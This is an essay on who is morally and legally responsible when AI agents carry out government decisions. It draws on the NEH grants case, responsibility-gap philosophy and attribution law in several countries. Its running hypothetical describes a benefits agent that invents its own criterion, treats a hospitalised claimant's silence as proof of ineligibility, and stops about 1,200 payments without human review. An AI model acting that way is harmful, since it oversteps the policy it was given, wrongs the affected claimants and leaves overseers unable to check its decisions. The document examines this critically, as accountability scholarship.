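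The written record would therefore have been longer but would have covered less. Logs capture what an agent received and did, while emails also capture what officials thought of each other's plans, because they write down their views when they need to persuade or warn a colleague. Logs can also be incomplete, as the officials' messages were. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app, and its automatic deletion setting had erased some of their messages. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and partly because she saw no proof of an intent to hide them. The witnesses' descriptions of how they had used the app helped her decide. If part of an agent's log were missing, a court would likewise need a person to explain why.

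Disclosure played a modest part in the real case. Two NEH officials told grantees by email that DOGE had cancelled their awards, and one of them, the chief information officer, said that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening". These were ordinary replies to upset grantees, but they became evidence of who had made the decision. An agent answering the same grantees would probably have repeated the official notice. Nobody at the NEH seems to have exposed the use of ChatGPT, and McDonald could not have done so, because nobody had told him about it. Insiders can reveal only what their superiors let them see, and fewer insiders see anything worth disclosing when agents carry out a policy from start to finish.

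Testimony would have lost most of its detail. Lawyers could still question whoever wrote the instruction, subject to the usual limits on asking officials about their reasoning, and could ask what that person meant by "priorities". But if they asked about the whaling museum, the truthful answer would be that nobody had considered it. That answer would have some value as an admission that grantees received no individual consideration. The court still would not learn whether the official wanted that result, would have reversed it if asked, or had even thought about it. Fox could not explain how ChatGPT worked either, but he could say whether he agreed with its conclusions.

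Of these functions, the agent would have changed punishment least, because the court punished nobody. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, and the order bound the government as an institution. This may help explain why neither McDonald nor Cavanaugh behaved like Dean. McDonald could have said under oath that DOGE had overruled him, as his own email suggested, but he claimed the decision as his own. Cavanaugh could have pointed to the White House but did the opposite. Both may have been telling the truth as they saw it, but neither faced a personal penalty in the case that he could have reduced by naming someone above him.

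### Do human subordinates deserve this much credit?

Long before AI, human bureaucracies made it hard to tell who was responsible for what they did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Hannah Arendt had made a harsher complaint in *On Violence* (1970), where she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical form of rule, because it leaves no one who can answer for what is done.

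The NEH case supports much of this. Staff drew up the first ratings, Fox extended them, Cavanaugh applied pressure and McDonald let DOGE use his name. Each could point to somebody else, and the government's lawyers pointed to McDonald and to ChatGPT. If the litigation had ended with the 27 documents, Arendt's description would have fitted well, because those documents did not identify anyone who had selected any of the grants.

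Even the scandals on O'Keefe and colleagues' list show subordinates hiding abuses as well as exposing them. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Most of the men there obeyed or kept quiet, and officers covered up the killings. A year passed before Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about them from others, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon. Courts-martial eventually convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley. Disclosure worked, but late, and punishing a single junior officer did little to hold to account the people who had planned the operation or concealed the killings, since a subordinate who takes all the blame can protect a leader better than silence would.

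It is therefore fairer to compare agents with officials who mostly comply, sometimes object and usually leave evidence of both than with officials who always refuse unlawful orders and always tell the truth. Where an official would have obeyed without comment and written nothing down, a court could learn more from an agent with a complete log.

Like Bovens, Thompson wanted to judge officials by their own contributions, even when many people were involved. That requires evidence about individuals, which in the NEH case became available only after a lawsuit, a court order and 13 months. The plaintiffs' lawyers could question four people and check their accounts against each other and against 3,700 documents. If an AI agent had done the whole job, the lawyers might have had only one person to question, and he could have truthfully said that he typed an instruction and never looked at a grant.

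## If no human made the decision, is anyone morally responsible for it?

Suppose one of the 1,200 people who wrongly lost their benefits was in hospital when the agency's letter arrived. She did not reply, and the AI agent treated her silence as proof that she no longer qualified. She could reasonably have blamed a caseworker who drew that conclusion. But the minister had asked only that payments to ineligible people stop, the engineers had never heard of her, and no official opened her file.

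### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Moral responsibility is usually thought to require knowing the relevant facts and having control over what happened, including a free choice between real alternatives. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) asks who meets these conditions when a machine learns for itself.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual is the basis for dividing responsibility between operator and manufacturer. Operators learn from it what the machine will do, which gives them control over the machine. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

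Matthias argues that learning machines make this arrangement unworkable. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error strands a passenger on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Better programming would not have removed all such errors, since the system learns by making them. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control, so Matthias considers it unjust to blame either.

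Many current AI agents do not learn in this way, because the underlying model stays fixed while they work. But Matthias's argument requires only that nobody could predict or control the act, and an agent that devises its own criteria from a one-line goal may meet that condition. The argument is weaker if the agent wrote the criteria down before sending the letters, because an official could then have read them, and people who could easily have checked have a weak excuse for not knowing.

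Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons that could not justify the attack. Sparrow rejects blaming the designers, the commanding officer or the machine. He argues that the more autonomous a machine is, the less anyone else is responsible for its actions, and that punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and why.

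Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that this dilemma covers a narrow range of machines, those independent enough to choose their own ends but unable to feel pain or pleasure. The benefits agent probably falls outside this range, because it chose the criteria but the minister chose the end. Sparrow's argument therefore does less than Matthias's to excuse the minister.

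### Punishment and the other gaps

The philosopher John Danaher described a related problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). After a serious wrong, people often want someone to suffer for it, even if the victim has been compensated. When a robot causes the harm, punishing the robot is pointless, and its makers and users may not deserve punishment. Even if the agency repaid the woman in hospital with interest, she might still want to see someone punished.

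People who think punishment is justified only by its good effects may see nothing missing once the agency has repaid her and corrected the agent. But they still have reason to worry about a risk Danaher raised, that people will look for a scapegoat. In a ministry, the scapegoat could be the junior official who happened to be watching the dashboard.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are at least four gaps and that Matthias identified only one, the gap in culpability. Each gap could appear in the benefits example.

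| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control | The minister, the engineers and the agency's managers can all truthfully say that they did not foresee the stop |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to each other | The manager who launched the agent cannot tell a colleague why it treated silence as proof |
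| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain a decision to a forum | A contractor keeps the agent's workings secret, so the agency head can give parliament only totals |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody thought it was their job to ask what would happen to claimants in hospital |

Closing one gap can leave another open. A full explanation of the agent's reasoning might satisfy a parliamentary committee, but it would not show that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. The gap in active responsibility opens before any harm occurs and can help cause the gap in culpability. If the agency had told a manager to look for claimants who could not reply, that manager would have known enough to deserve blame for ignoring them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that these gaps can arise without learning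 software, because large bureaucracies have long produced culpability gaps through the problem of many hands.

### Does the gap exist?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility takes several forms and that people hold each other responsible in flexible ways. Someone who is not a fair target for anger may still have to explain their judgement. The minister clearly made a judgement that calls for an explanation, by choosing the goal and letting an agent pursue it without human sign-off. It is harder to show that the minister is therefore to blame for the woman's lost payment.

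*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's idea of the machine is incoherent. Software that really makes decisions should be responsible for them; otherwise, its behaviour comes from decisions that people made earlier. This argument makes the minister responsible only if the minister took part in those earlier decisions. Setting the goal was one of them, but engineers and managers probably made most of the others.

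In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among the people in it, so it can do the same when one of them uses an autonomous weapon. A ministry has a hierarchy too, but the minister carries a substantial share of responsibility only if he or she made identifiable choices about the agent, such as how much testing it needed or what it was allowed to do. A minister who left all this to the agency head would be responsible for the goal, the decision to delegate and any failure to supervise.

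### Responsibility for taking the risk

Another reply is that although nobody could have predicted the particular mistake, whoever chose to deploy an unpredictable system is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission, where it unlawfully kills civilians. They argue that if the commander had enough knowledge and training, it is reasonable to blame him for deciding to use it. They say the same of the head of a road safety agency who knowingly allows an unpredictable car onto public roads.

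On this view, the minister deserves blame only if they knew the agent could make serious mistakes or had a duty to find out. They must also have had a realistic alternative, such as a trial on a few hundred cases, and the risk must have been unreasonable. A minister who had read a test report showing a 3% error rate would meet the knowledge condition. If officials had misled the minister about the tests, the minister might not meet it, but a minister who deliberately avoided asking would have little excuse.

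Matthias does not think statistics of this kind settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, this is no guarantee against errors. His point is fair for a single lift, but less convincing for a decision that affects 40,000 people at once. The minister cannot know which claimants will wrongly lose their money, but can expect that about 1,200 will. A factory owner who expects an unguarded machine to injure several workers a year is not excused by not knowing which workers it will injure.

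Judging whether the risk was reasonable is harder. Suppose caseworkers would have got 5% of the cases wrong, which is 2,000 people. The agent then makes 800 fewer mistakes, and the minister may have chosen well. The woman in hospital still loses her money, and possibly no one deserves blame for it.

Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would accept such cases. Society tolerates the occasional bridge collapse when everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate similar failures of AI, provided its makers reduce the overall risk and the risk to each person as far as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet established what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers should not decide this alone. In the benefits example, an average error rate of 3% could hide a far higher rate among people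 in hospital, and a minister who never asked about this would struggle to show that the risk was fair.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high military or political standing could publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person need not have caused a particular act to be responsible for it. The minister would be covered only if he or she had agreed willingly and with a good understanding of what the agent might do. Taking office could count as agreement if the duties of the post spelled this out.

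However, such an agreement probably cannot create blame. Someone who offers to take the blame for a stranger's crime does not become guilty of it. The blank check makes more sense as a promise to explain, make amends or resign.

### Keeping responsibility among humans

Schmitz and Bryson want bureaucracies to keep all responsibility within a network of human officials. In their moral agency framework, an AI system can act but has no moral status, so it cannot bear responsibility. They compare it to the muscles and ligaments of an organisation. They want to avoid ethics sinks, which arise when people hide a responsibility gap by wrongly treating the software as a moral agent. The US government's lawyers tried something similar with ChatGPT in the humanities grants case.

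The framework's three rules are that agencies should maintain clear and just lines of human accountability, ensure that people can verify the system's work, and use AI only where it does not undermine the faithful application of legislation or the long-term stability of government. The people held accountable must have both discretion and something to lose. Schmitz and Bryson warn against using officials as "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for systems they could not control.

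An official can check an agent's decision to stop a payment without understanding how the model works, by comparing the agent's reason with the claimant's file. Checking a random sample of 400 files at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours and would probably turn up around 12 wrongful stops. Schmitz and Bryson consider it illegitimate to credit or blame anyone for output that humans cannot check at all.

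Under this framework, the minister can be responsible only if he or she had real discretion over the agent, can face a penalty, and has officials who can check its work. All three conditions could hold in the benefits example. But Schmitz and Bryson also reserve the choice between contested policies for humans, and whether silence should count against a claimant is such a choice. They would consider it negligent to leave that choice to the agent, and would look for whoever approved doing so. Their framework is a set of design rules, and it does not prove that someone in an agency that broke those rules deserves blame for each mistake.

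*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes making some AI agents sanctionable themselves, much as maritime law lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. The paper notes that an AI agent's owner might likewise avoid liability by claiming not to have controlled or foreseen its decisions. But the paper's hardest cases involve agents with no identifiable owner, and a government agent has one. Fining the benefits agent would only move public money between government accounts and give the minister something else to blame.

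### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use mathematics to argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among the individual members can be legitimate. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which both people and AI agents can hold, and set out four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
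- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have given to the outcome when it acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member must have a share above some minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

These can conflict when people and AI agents influence each other in a feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent from 0 to 1 on how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and on how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, then multiply the two scores. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop.

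Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's distinctive outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability axiom then limits each member's share to 1 − Λ, and the shares of all n members to n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms conflict whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three, the threshold for Λ is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can carry at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of it is left with nobody. Audits and explanations help only if they make the agent less autonomous.

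The theorem also requires that each AI agent's behaviour be at least approximately a mixture of following human wishes and acting independently, and that the loop settle into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real deployments.

#### Does a government meet the conditions?

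The theorem does not apply without a loop, however autonomous the agents are. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example from government, 20 elected officials and staff review everything that four AI systems produce. There is no loop because information flows only from the systems to the officials. A fixed chain of command also has no loop if nothing flows back to the agent. This includes a minister who gives an agent a goal and waits for the results, even if nobody reviews the individual cases.

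In practice, the minister and the agent will often form a loop. If the minister watches a dashboard and adjusts the instructions while the agent adapts, they form a loop of two, which has a threshold of 0.5. An agent that scores 0.8 for acting independently and 0.7 for independent beliefs has a Λ of 0.56, which is above the threshold, so 12% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Oddly, the theorem then applies to a minister who supervises the agent but not to one who stops supervising it.

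The agent may also form a loop with claimants if it adapts to their objections. If claimants count as members in the model, only the agent and the woman in hospital could be responsible for the outcomes specific to their loop, and the minister's share would be zero. This follows from the proof's assumption that people outside a loop have no effect on those outcomes, which poorly describes a minister whose order started the process.

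The step from autonomy to foreseeability is also doubtful, because people can often predict a result without predicting the reasoning behind it. The minister might have no idea how the agent reaches its decisions and still be almost certain, from a 3% error rate, that some people will wrongly lose their payments, so the limit of 1 − Λ does not hold for an outcome like that.

Even where the limit holds, the foreseeability axiom is questionable. If someone plays Russian roulette with another person's life, the chance of death is one in six, so the axiom would limit the player's responsibility for the death to a sixth. Anyone who blames people for the risks they knowingly take would reject this.

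The theorem also fits badly with Schmitz and Bryson's view that software cannot hold responsibility. If only humans can have shares of responsibility, the shares in a loop with one human can total 1 only if Λ is zero, because that person's share cannot exceed 1 − Λ. Some of the divisions that Tibebu and Shemtaga count as legitimate therefore assign some responsibility to software that nobody can meaningfully punish.

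Their analysis is more useful for setting out a government's options, which are to limit the agent's autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or name an overseer who takes responsibility regardless of whether they caused or foresaw the outcome, much as in the blank check proposal. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that the conflict disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Holding the benefits agency responsible as a body would therefore avoid the conflict, but it would not identify a responsible person.

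### Deserving blame and having to answer

A duty to answer, unlike blame, can come from a rule. Parliament can attach this duty to an office before anything goes wrong and enforce it without first deciding whether the office-holder is to blame. Parliament could require the minister to explain why the agent treated silence as proof, what tests it had passed and when the 1,200 people will get their money back.

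If the minister tested the agent carefully and had good reason to think it would make fewer mistakes than caseworkers, it may be that nobody deserves blame for the mistakes it does make. No rule can change that, because a rule cannot make someone blameworthy. If the minister instead ignored a warning about hospital patients, the minister deserves blame but does not have to answer for the decision unless a committee or court has the power to demand an explanation.

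Matthias's argument may excuse people from blame for mistakes they could not foresee, but it does not excuse a government from deciding who must explain those mistakes. The government can decide that before the agent sends its first letter, because it does not need to know what the agent will do.

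## Whose decision is it in law when an agent acts?

A court can treat a stopped payment as the government's act without finding anyone to blame, because public law relies on attribution, which means treating an act as that of a particular person, office or body. When a caseworker wrongly stops a payment, the claimant brings her case against the minister or agency whose power the caseworker used, and she may never learn the caseworker's name. Judges developed the rules of attribution for officials who think about cases, and in Australia they have made that thinking part of what a decision is. This may make the rules harder to apply to an AI agent, which otherwise appears to fit them well because the office and its powers are still there.

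### Why an official's decision counts as the minister's

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory owned by a company called Carltona. The power to requisition it belonged to the Commissioners of Works, whose functions a minister exercised, but a civil servant had handled the matter and signed the notice. Carltona argued that the wrong person had decided, and in 1943 the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so officials exercise them under the minister's authority, and constitutionally the official's decision is the minister's own.

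This is the Carltona principle. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), a webinar by a barristers' chambers, collects later judgments that describe the official as the minister's alter ego and reject the language of agency or delegation. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* describes the principle as an implied power to authorise an official, which can exist even if the statute has no express power to delegate.

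Lord Greene made this principle conditional on the minister answering to Parliament, both for what officials do and for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently. It therefore assumes that an official exercises judgement in the minister's place, and that the minister chose that official sensibly and kept authority over them.

In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned British government lawyers not to assume that software can take an official's place. He added that a statutory power to delegate to a human decision-maker may not permit "delegation" to an automated system. An authority should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way at all. He thought the question might not matter much where an official actively decides with AI's help, but that it becomes a real one once people only watch over the system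 or have no part in the decision.

The principle could arguably be extended to software. No minister could read 40,000 benefit files, so Lord Greene's practical reason applies fully, and a minister could answer for choosing unfit software much as they would for choosing an unfit official. The argument is stronger for a program that applies the minister's own rule than for the benefits agent, because the minister neither made the agent's rule about silence nor chose a person to make it.

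Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, concludes for a different reason that the rule against delegation faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithmic decisions. The rule was supposed to keep discretion, and with it political accountability, with the right decision-makers, but courts have since made it so permissive that it allows a great deal of delegation. If the rule was already doing little to keep ministers involved, extending it to cover agents would do little more than keep the decision in the minister's name.

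Courts do sometimes require a minister to make a decision personally. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, in Northern Ireland under an order that a junior minister had approved. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of State should have considered the order personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Daly explains in *Escape from Carltona?* that it mattered to the court that the power could keep someone in custody indefinitely. An AI agent certainly could not make a decision that even a junior minister could not make for the Secretary of State.

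### A tax letter that was not a decision

An awkward precedent for automated government is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case about a letter that a tax officer sent without reading it. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano took the request, spoke to both men and noted that Pintarich should pay the underlying tax while the office considered the interest.

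Celantano then keyed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter dated 8 December 2014. It stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. That was about A$318,000 less than the total on Pintarich's last statement. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He also testified that he had made no decision to cancel anything, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority.

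Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the interest, so the office had no power to decide again. All three appeal judges agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision.

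Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have looked at whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The tax office's letter about Pintarich's request would pass that test, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr compared the tax office's letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without reading, which nobody would let the official disown.

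In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it considered the appeal too unlikely to succeed (The Tax Institute, 2018). The tax office later endorsed the majority's reasoning, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

*Pintarich* concerned a mistake, as the tax office had never meant the template to decide anything. But its test is also hard to reconcile with end-to-end execution, which is designed to work without a human mental process. *Addressing disconnection* identifies the same mismatch across Australian law, where courts emphasise a human mental process but many automated decisions involve little or no human input. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, goes further and argues that lawyers should be sceptical that statutory powers can be automated until the systems meet public law's standards, because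 public law by default gives responsibility for a statutory power to a human being.

A finding that the agent made no decision could help or hurt a claimant. If the benefits agency needs a valid decision before it can stop a payment, and the agent's stop is not a decision, the woman in hospital never lost her entitlement and the agency owes her the money. But a claimant who received a letter cancelling a debt would be in Pintarich's position, and the agency could go back on its promise. An important Australian statute on judicial review, in which a court examines the lawfulness of official action, mostly covers "decisions", so the agency might also argue that the court had nothing to review. This argument would probably not defeat the claim of the woman in hospital, because Australian courts have other ways to restrain officials, but the agency's lawyers could contest the point before the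 court considered her case.

### Statutes that treat the computer's output as the office-holder's

Legislatures can avoid the problem by deeming, which means treating one thing in law as another. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decisions as those of a government agency. Similarly, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under his or her control, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. The Migration Act has an equivalent provision for the immigration minister.

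Britain has a similar rule for benefits. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. This is slightly more useful for accountability than the Australian wording because someone in the department must be in charge of the computer, though that officer need not know anything about a particular claimant.

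These provisions settle the question on which Pintarich lost, but may not settle every question about agents. Legislators in 1998 and 1999 had in mind programs that calculate a pension from a date of birth and a contribution record. A court would have to decide whether an agent that invents its own criteria is a program operating under the department head's "control". The department could argue that it has control because it can switch the agent off, and a claimant could reply that the department doesn't control a rule that no one has read. Sales notes that British courts treat an Act as "always speaking", so an old statute can cover new technology, though judges must still work out why Parliament wrote it as it did.

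Someone must also prove the link between the agent and the office. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap". When one department uses one agent, a signed order from the department head could close the gap. Closing it is harder when one department's agent hands part of the work to another department's agent, because each department has powers that the other lacks.

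Deeming does not make a bad decision lawful. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system calculated welfare debts by a faulty method and sent incorrect or inflated demands to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2019 the Federal Court held that the basis for raising the debts was irrational and therefore unlawful, as *Technology and Public Law* recounts.

### Germany, France and Italy

The author of an automated act is easier to identify in continental European law, which generally attributes the act to the public authority without requiring an individual's mental process. The debate there is about what the authority may leave to a machine.

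In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for evaluation. An agency could automate a fee based on a vehicle's weight, but not a permit that depends on whether a business owner is "reliable". Agents are sold mainly on their ability to handle the second kind of task, so section 35a rules out most of the uses that would justify buying one.

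German benefits law is looser. A parallel provision in the social code, section 31a of Book X, allows full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official, and the authority must take account of relevant facts that the automatic procedure would miss. A claimant's stay in hospital looks like such a fact. The practical problem is that somebody or something has to notice when a case needs an official, and in the benefits example that would be the agent.

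In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council upheld a provision of a data protection law that allowed authorities to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It upheld the provision because of the law's safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If someone appeals to the authority, it may not rely solely on the algorithm again. The Council added that the authority must master the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An authority therefore may not use, as the sole basis for a decision, an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

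Lawyers often describe this as a ban on self-learning algorithms. Read narrowly, such a ban might not cover an agent built on a fixed model. But the benefits agent could change its own criteria halfway through the 40,000 files, which seems to be what the Council was worried about. The benefits agency would also be in breach if it let the agent answer objections alone.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, attributes an algorithm's decision to the public body that holds the legal power to make it. That body must be able to verify that the algorithm's choices and results are logical and lawful. The court set out this position in rulings from 2019, after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home despite good rankings and vacancies nearer by. The court also required authorities to make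 the algorithm's criteria fully knowable.

Article 14 of Italy's AI law of September 2025 narrows this further. It limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and makes the person who decides solely responsible for the resulting measures. On its face, this bars an agent from carrying out a task from start to finish, although the effect will depend largely on how closely the person has to check the AI's work.

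### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

British data protection law used to prohibit machines from making significant decisions alone, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits such decisions for most kinds of personal data, subject to safeguards. Under these safeguards, people have had the right since 5 February 2026 to receive information about such a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

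The woman in hospital could use these rights to get an official to open her file for the first time. But the Act does not empower a minister to automate a decision that another statute entrusts to the minister personally. The power to do so still depends on Carltona or a deeming provision.

The safeguards also don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI heavily influenced the outcome. An agency that adds a conscientious human reviewer therefore no longer has to offer these rights. Huq turns to the common law to fill this gap, citing the *Tameside* case of 1976. The education secretary had ordered a council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools, without properly checking whether the council could select pupils for those schools in time. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the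 information needed to answer it.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority's inquiries should include whether the system is suitable and reliable. Sales likewise suggests that an authority may have to make reasonable inquiries about the risk of bias in a system it chooses to use. This would move the court's attention from the individual stop, which no official considered, to a person's choice of the agent. However, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and a minister with a favourable test report would probably satisfy the court.

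The rule against fettering discretion could be harder for an agency to satisfy. Someone with a discretionary power must be willing to consider exceptions to any policy. Sales thinks it may therefore be unlawful to automate such a power without oversight by the person who holds it. He adds that AI may have to serve only as an aid, for example by flagging cases for an official. He was speaking mainly of systems that apply rigid criteria. His objection would apply less to an agent that reads a hospital letter and makes an exception, but Parliament would still have given the discretion to someone else.

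The table applies these rules to the agent that stopped 40,000 payments.

| Rule | Whose act is the stop? | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, *Pintarich* test | Possibly nobody's | No mental process |
| Australia, section 6A | The department head's | Whether the agent was under the department head's control |
| Germany, social code | The authority's | Cases that called for an official |
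| France, 2018 ruling | The authority's | Rules that the agent wrote or changed without validation |
| Italy, 2019 rulings and 2025 law | The body that holds the power | A person must decide |
| United Kingdom, 1998 Act | The Secretary of State's | Whether the Act covers an agent that sets criteria |

### Reforms under way in 2026

Law reformers in three common-law countries agree that the present law is unsatisfactory. In its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales announced a project on automated decisions by public bodies. It said that fundamental questions, including whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to perform a particular statutory function, "remain unanswered". It called developing a coherent framework the most significant current challenge in public law. The project could lead to a general statute, reforms for particular departments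 or only a guide to good practice. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI more broadly to be "patchy and confused", with gaps that will leave some people without redress (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

New Zealand's justice minister requested a review of automated decision-making by government in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The commission will consider when automated decisions need legislative authority and how a statute should provide it. Its definition explicitly includes agentic systems that plan and act with limited supervision. The commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The Emirati government's two-year deadline for moving half its services to agents will have passed by then.

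Australia's Attorney-General is to lead the federal government's work on regulating automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a framework for these decisions was among the government's AI priorities in July 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with exceptions, and require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The bill would not itself authorise any automation, so agencies would still need a deeming provision elsewhere. Bills from independents rarely pass without government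 support.

### The United States: outsiders, officers and the record

American courts review "agency action", and an agency is an institution, so a claimant does not have to prove that an official reached a conclusion. The judge in the humanities grants case readily treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. In American law, it is harder to settle who may hold power and how a court can find out why they used it.

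An agency may usually delegate decisions to its own staff but not to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not let state commissions make decisions that Congress had given to the FCC. The court presumed that Congress permits delegation to subordinates and forbids delegation to outside parties unless it indicates otherwise. It reasoned that when an outsider decides, it becomes less clear who is accountable.

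An AI agent fits neither category neatly. It runs on the agency's instructions, but a private company usually trained the underlying model and may update it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the company advised and the regulator kept the final say. An agency could make the same argument about an AI agent whose work it can overrule, but the argument would be weaker if the agency never looked at that work.

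A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) argues that machine learning is comparable to the devices governments have long used for weighing and measuring, and that existing law can accommodate it if responsible officials deploy it appropriately. The comparison suits a model that estimates a quantity for an official, but it suits an agent less well because an agent, unlike a scale, can choose what to measure and what to do about the result.

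Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, anyone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises "significant authority" is an officer and must be appointed by the president, a court or a department head. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission and ordered a new hearing for a man one of them had ruled against. A claimant could argue that an agent that ends people's benefits exercises as much authority as those judges did, without having been appointed. The government would answer that the clause covers only human office-holders, and that the agent is a tool of whichever officer launched it.

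*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) may help the government more than its opponents. The Supreme Court found that patent judges had too much power because no superior could review their decisions. It therefore allowed the head of the patent office to review them, but did not require review of every case. By analogy, an agency might satisfy the clause by giving a properly appointed officer the power to reverse the agent, even if that officer seldom used it. The chain of command would then be formally complete even if the 40,000 files went unread. The Supreme Court has not applied either ruling to an AI agent.

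#### Reviewing reasons that nobody had

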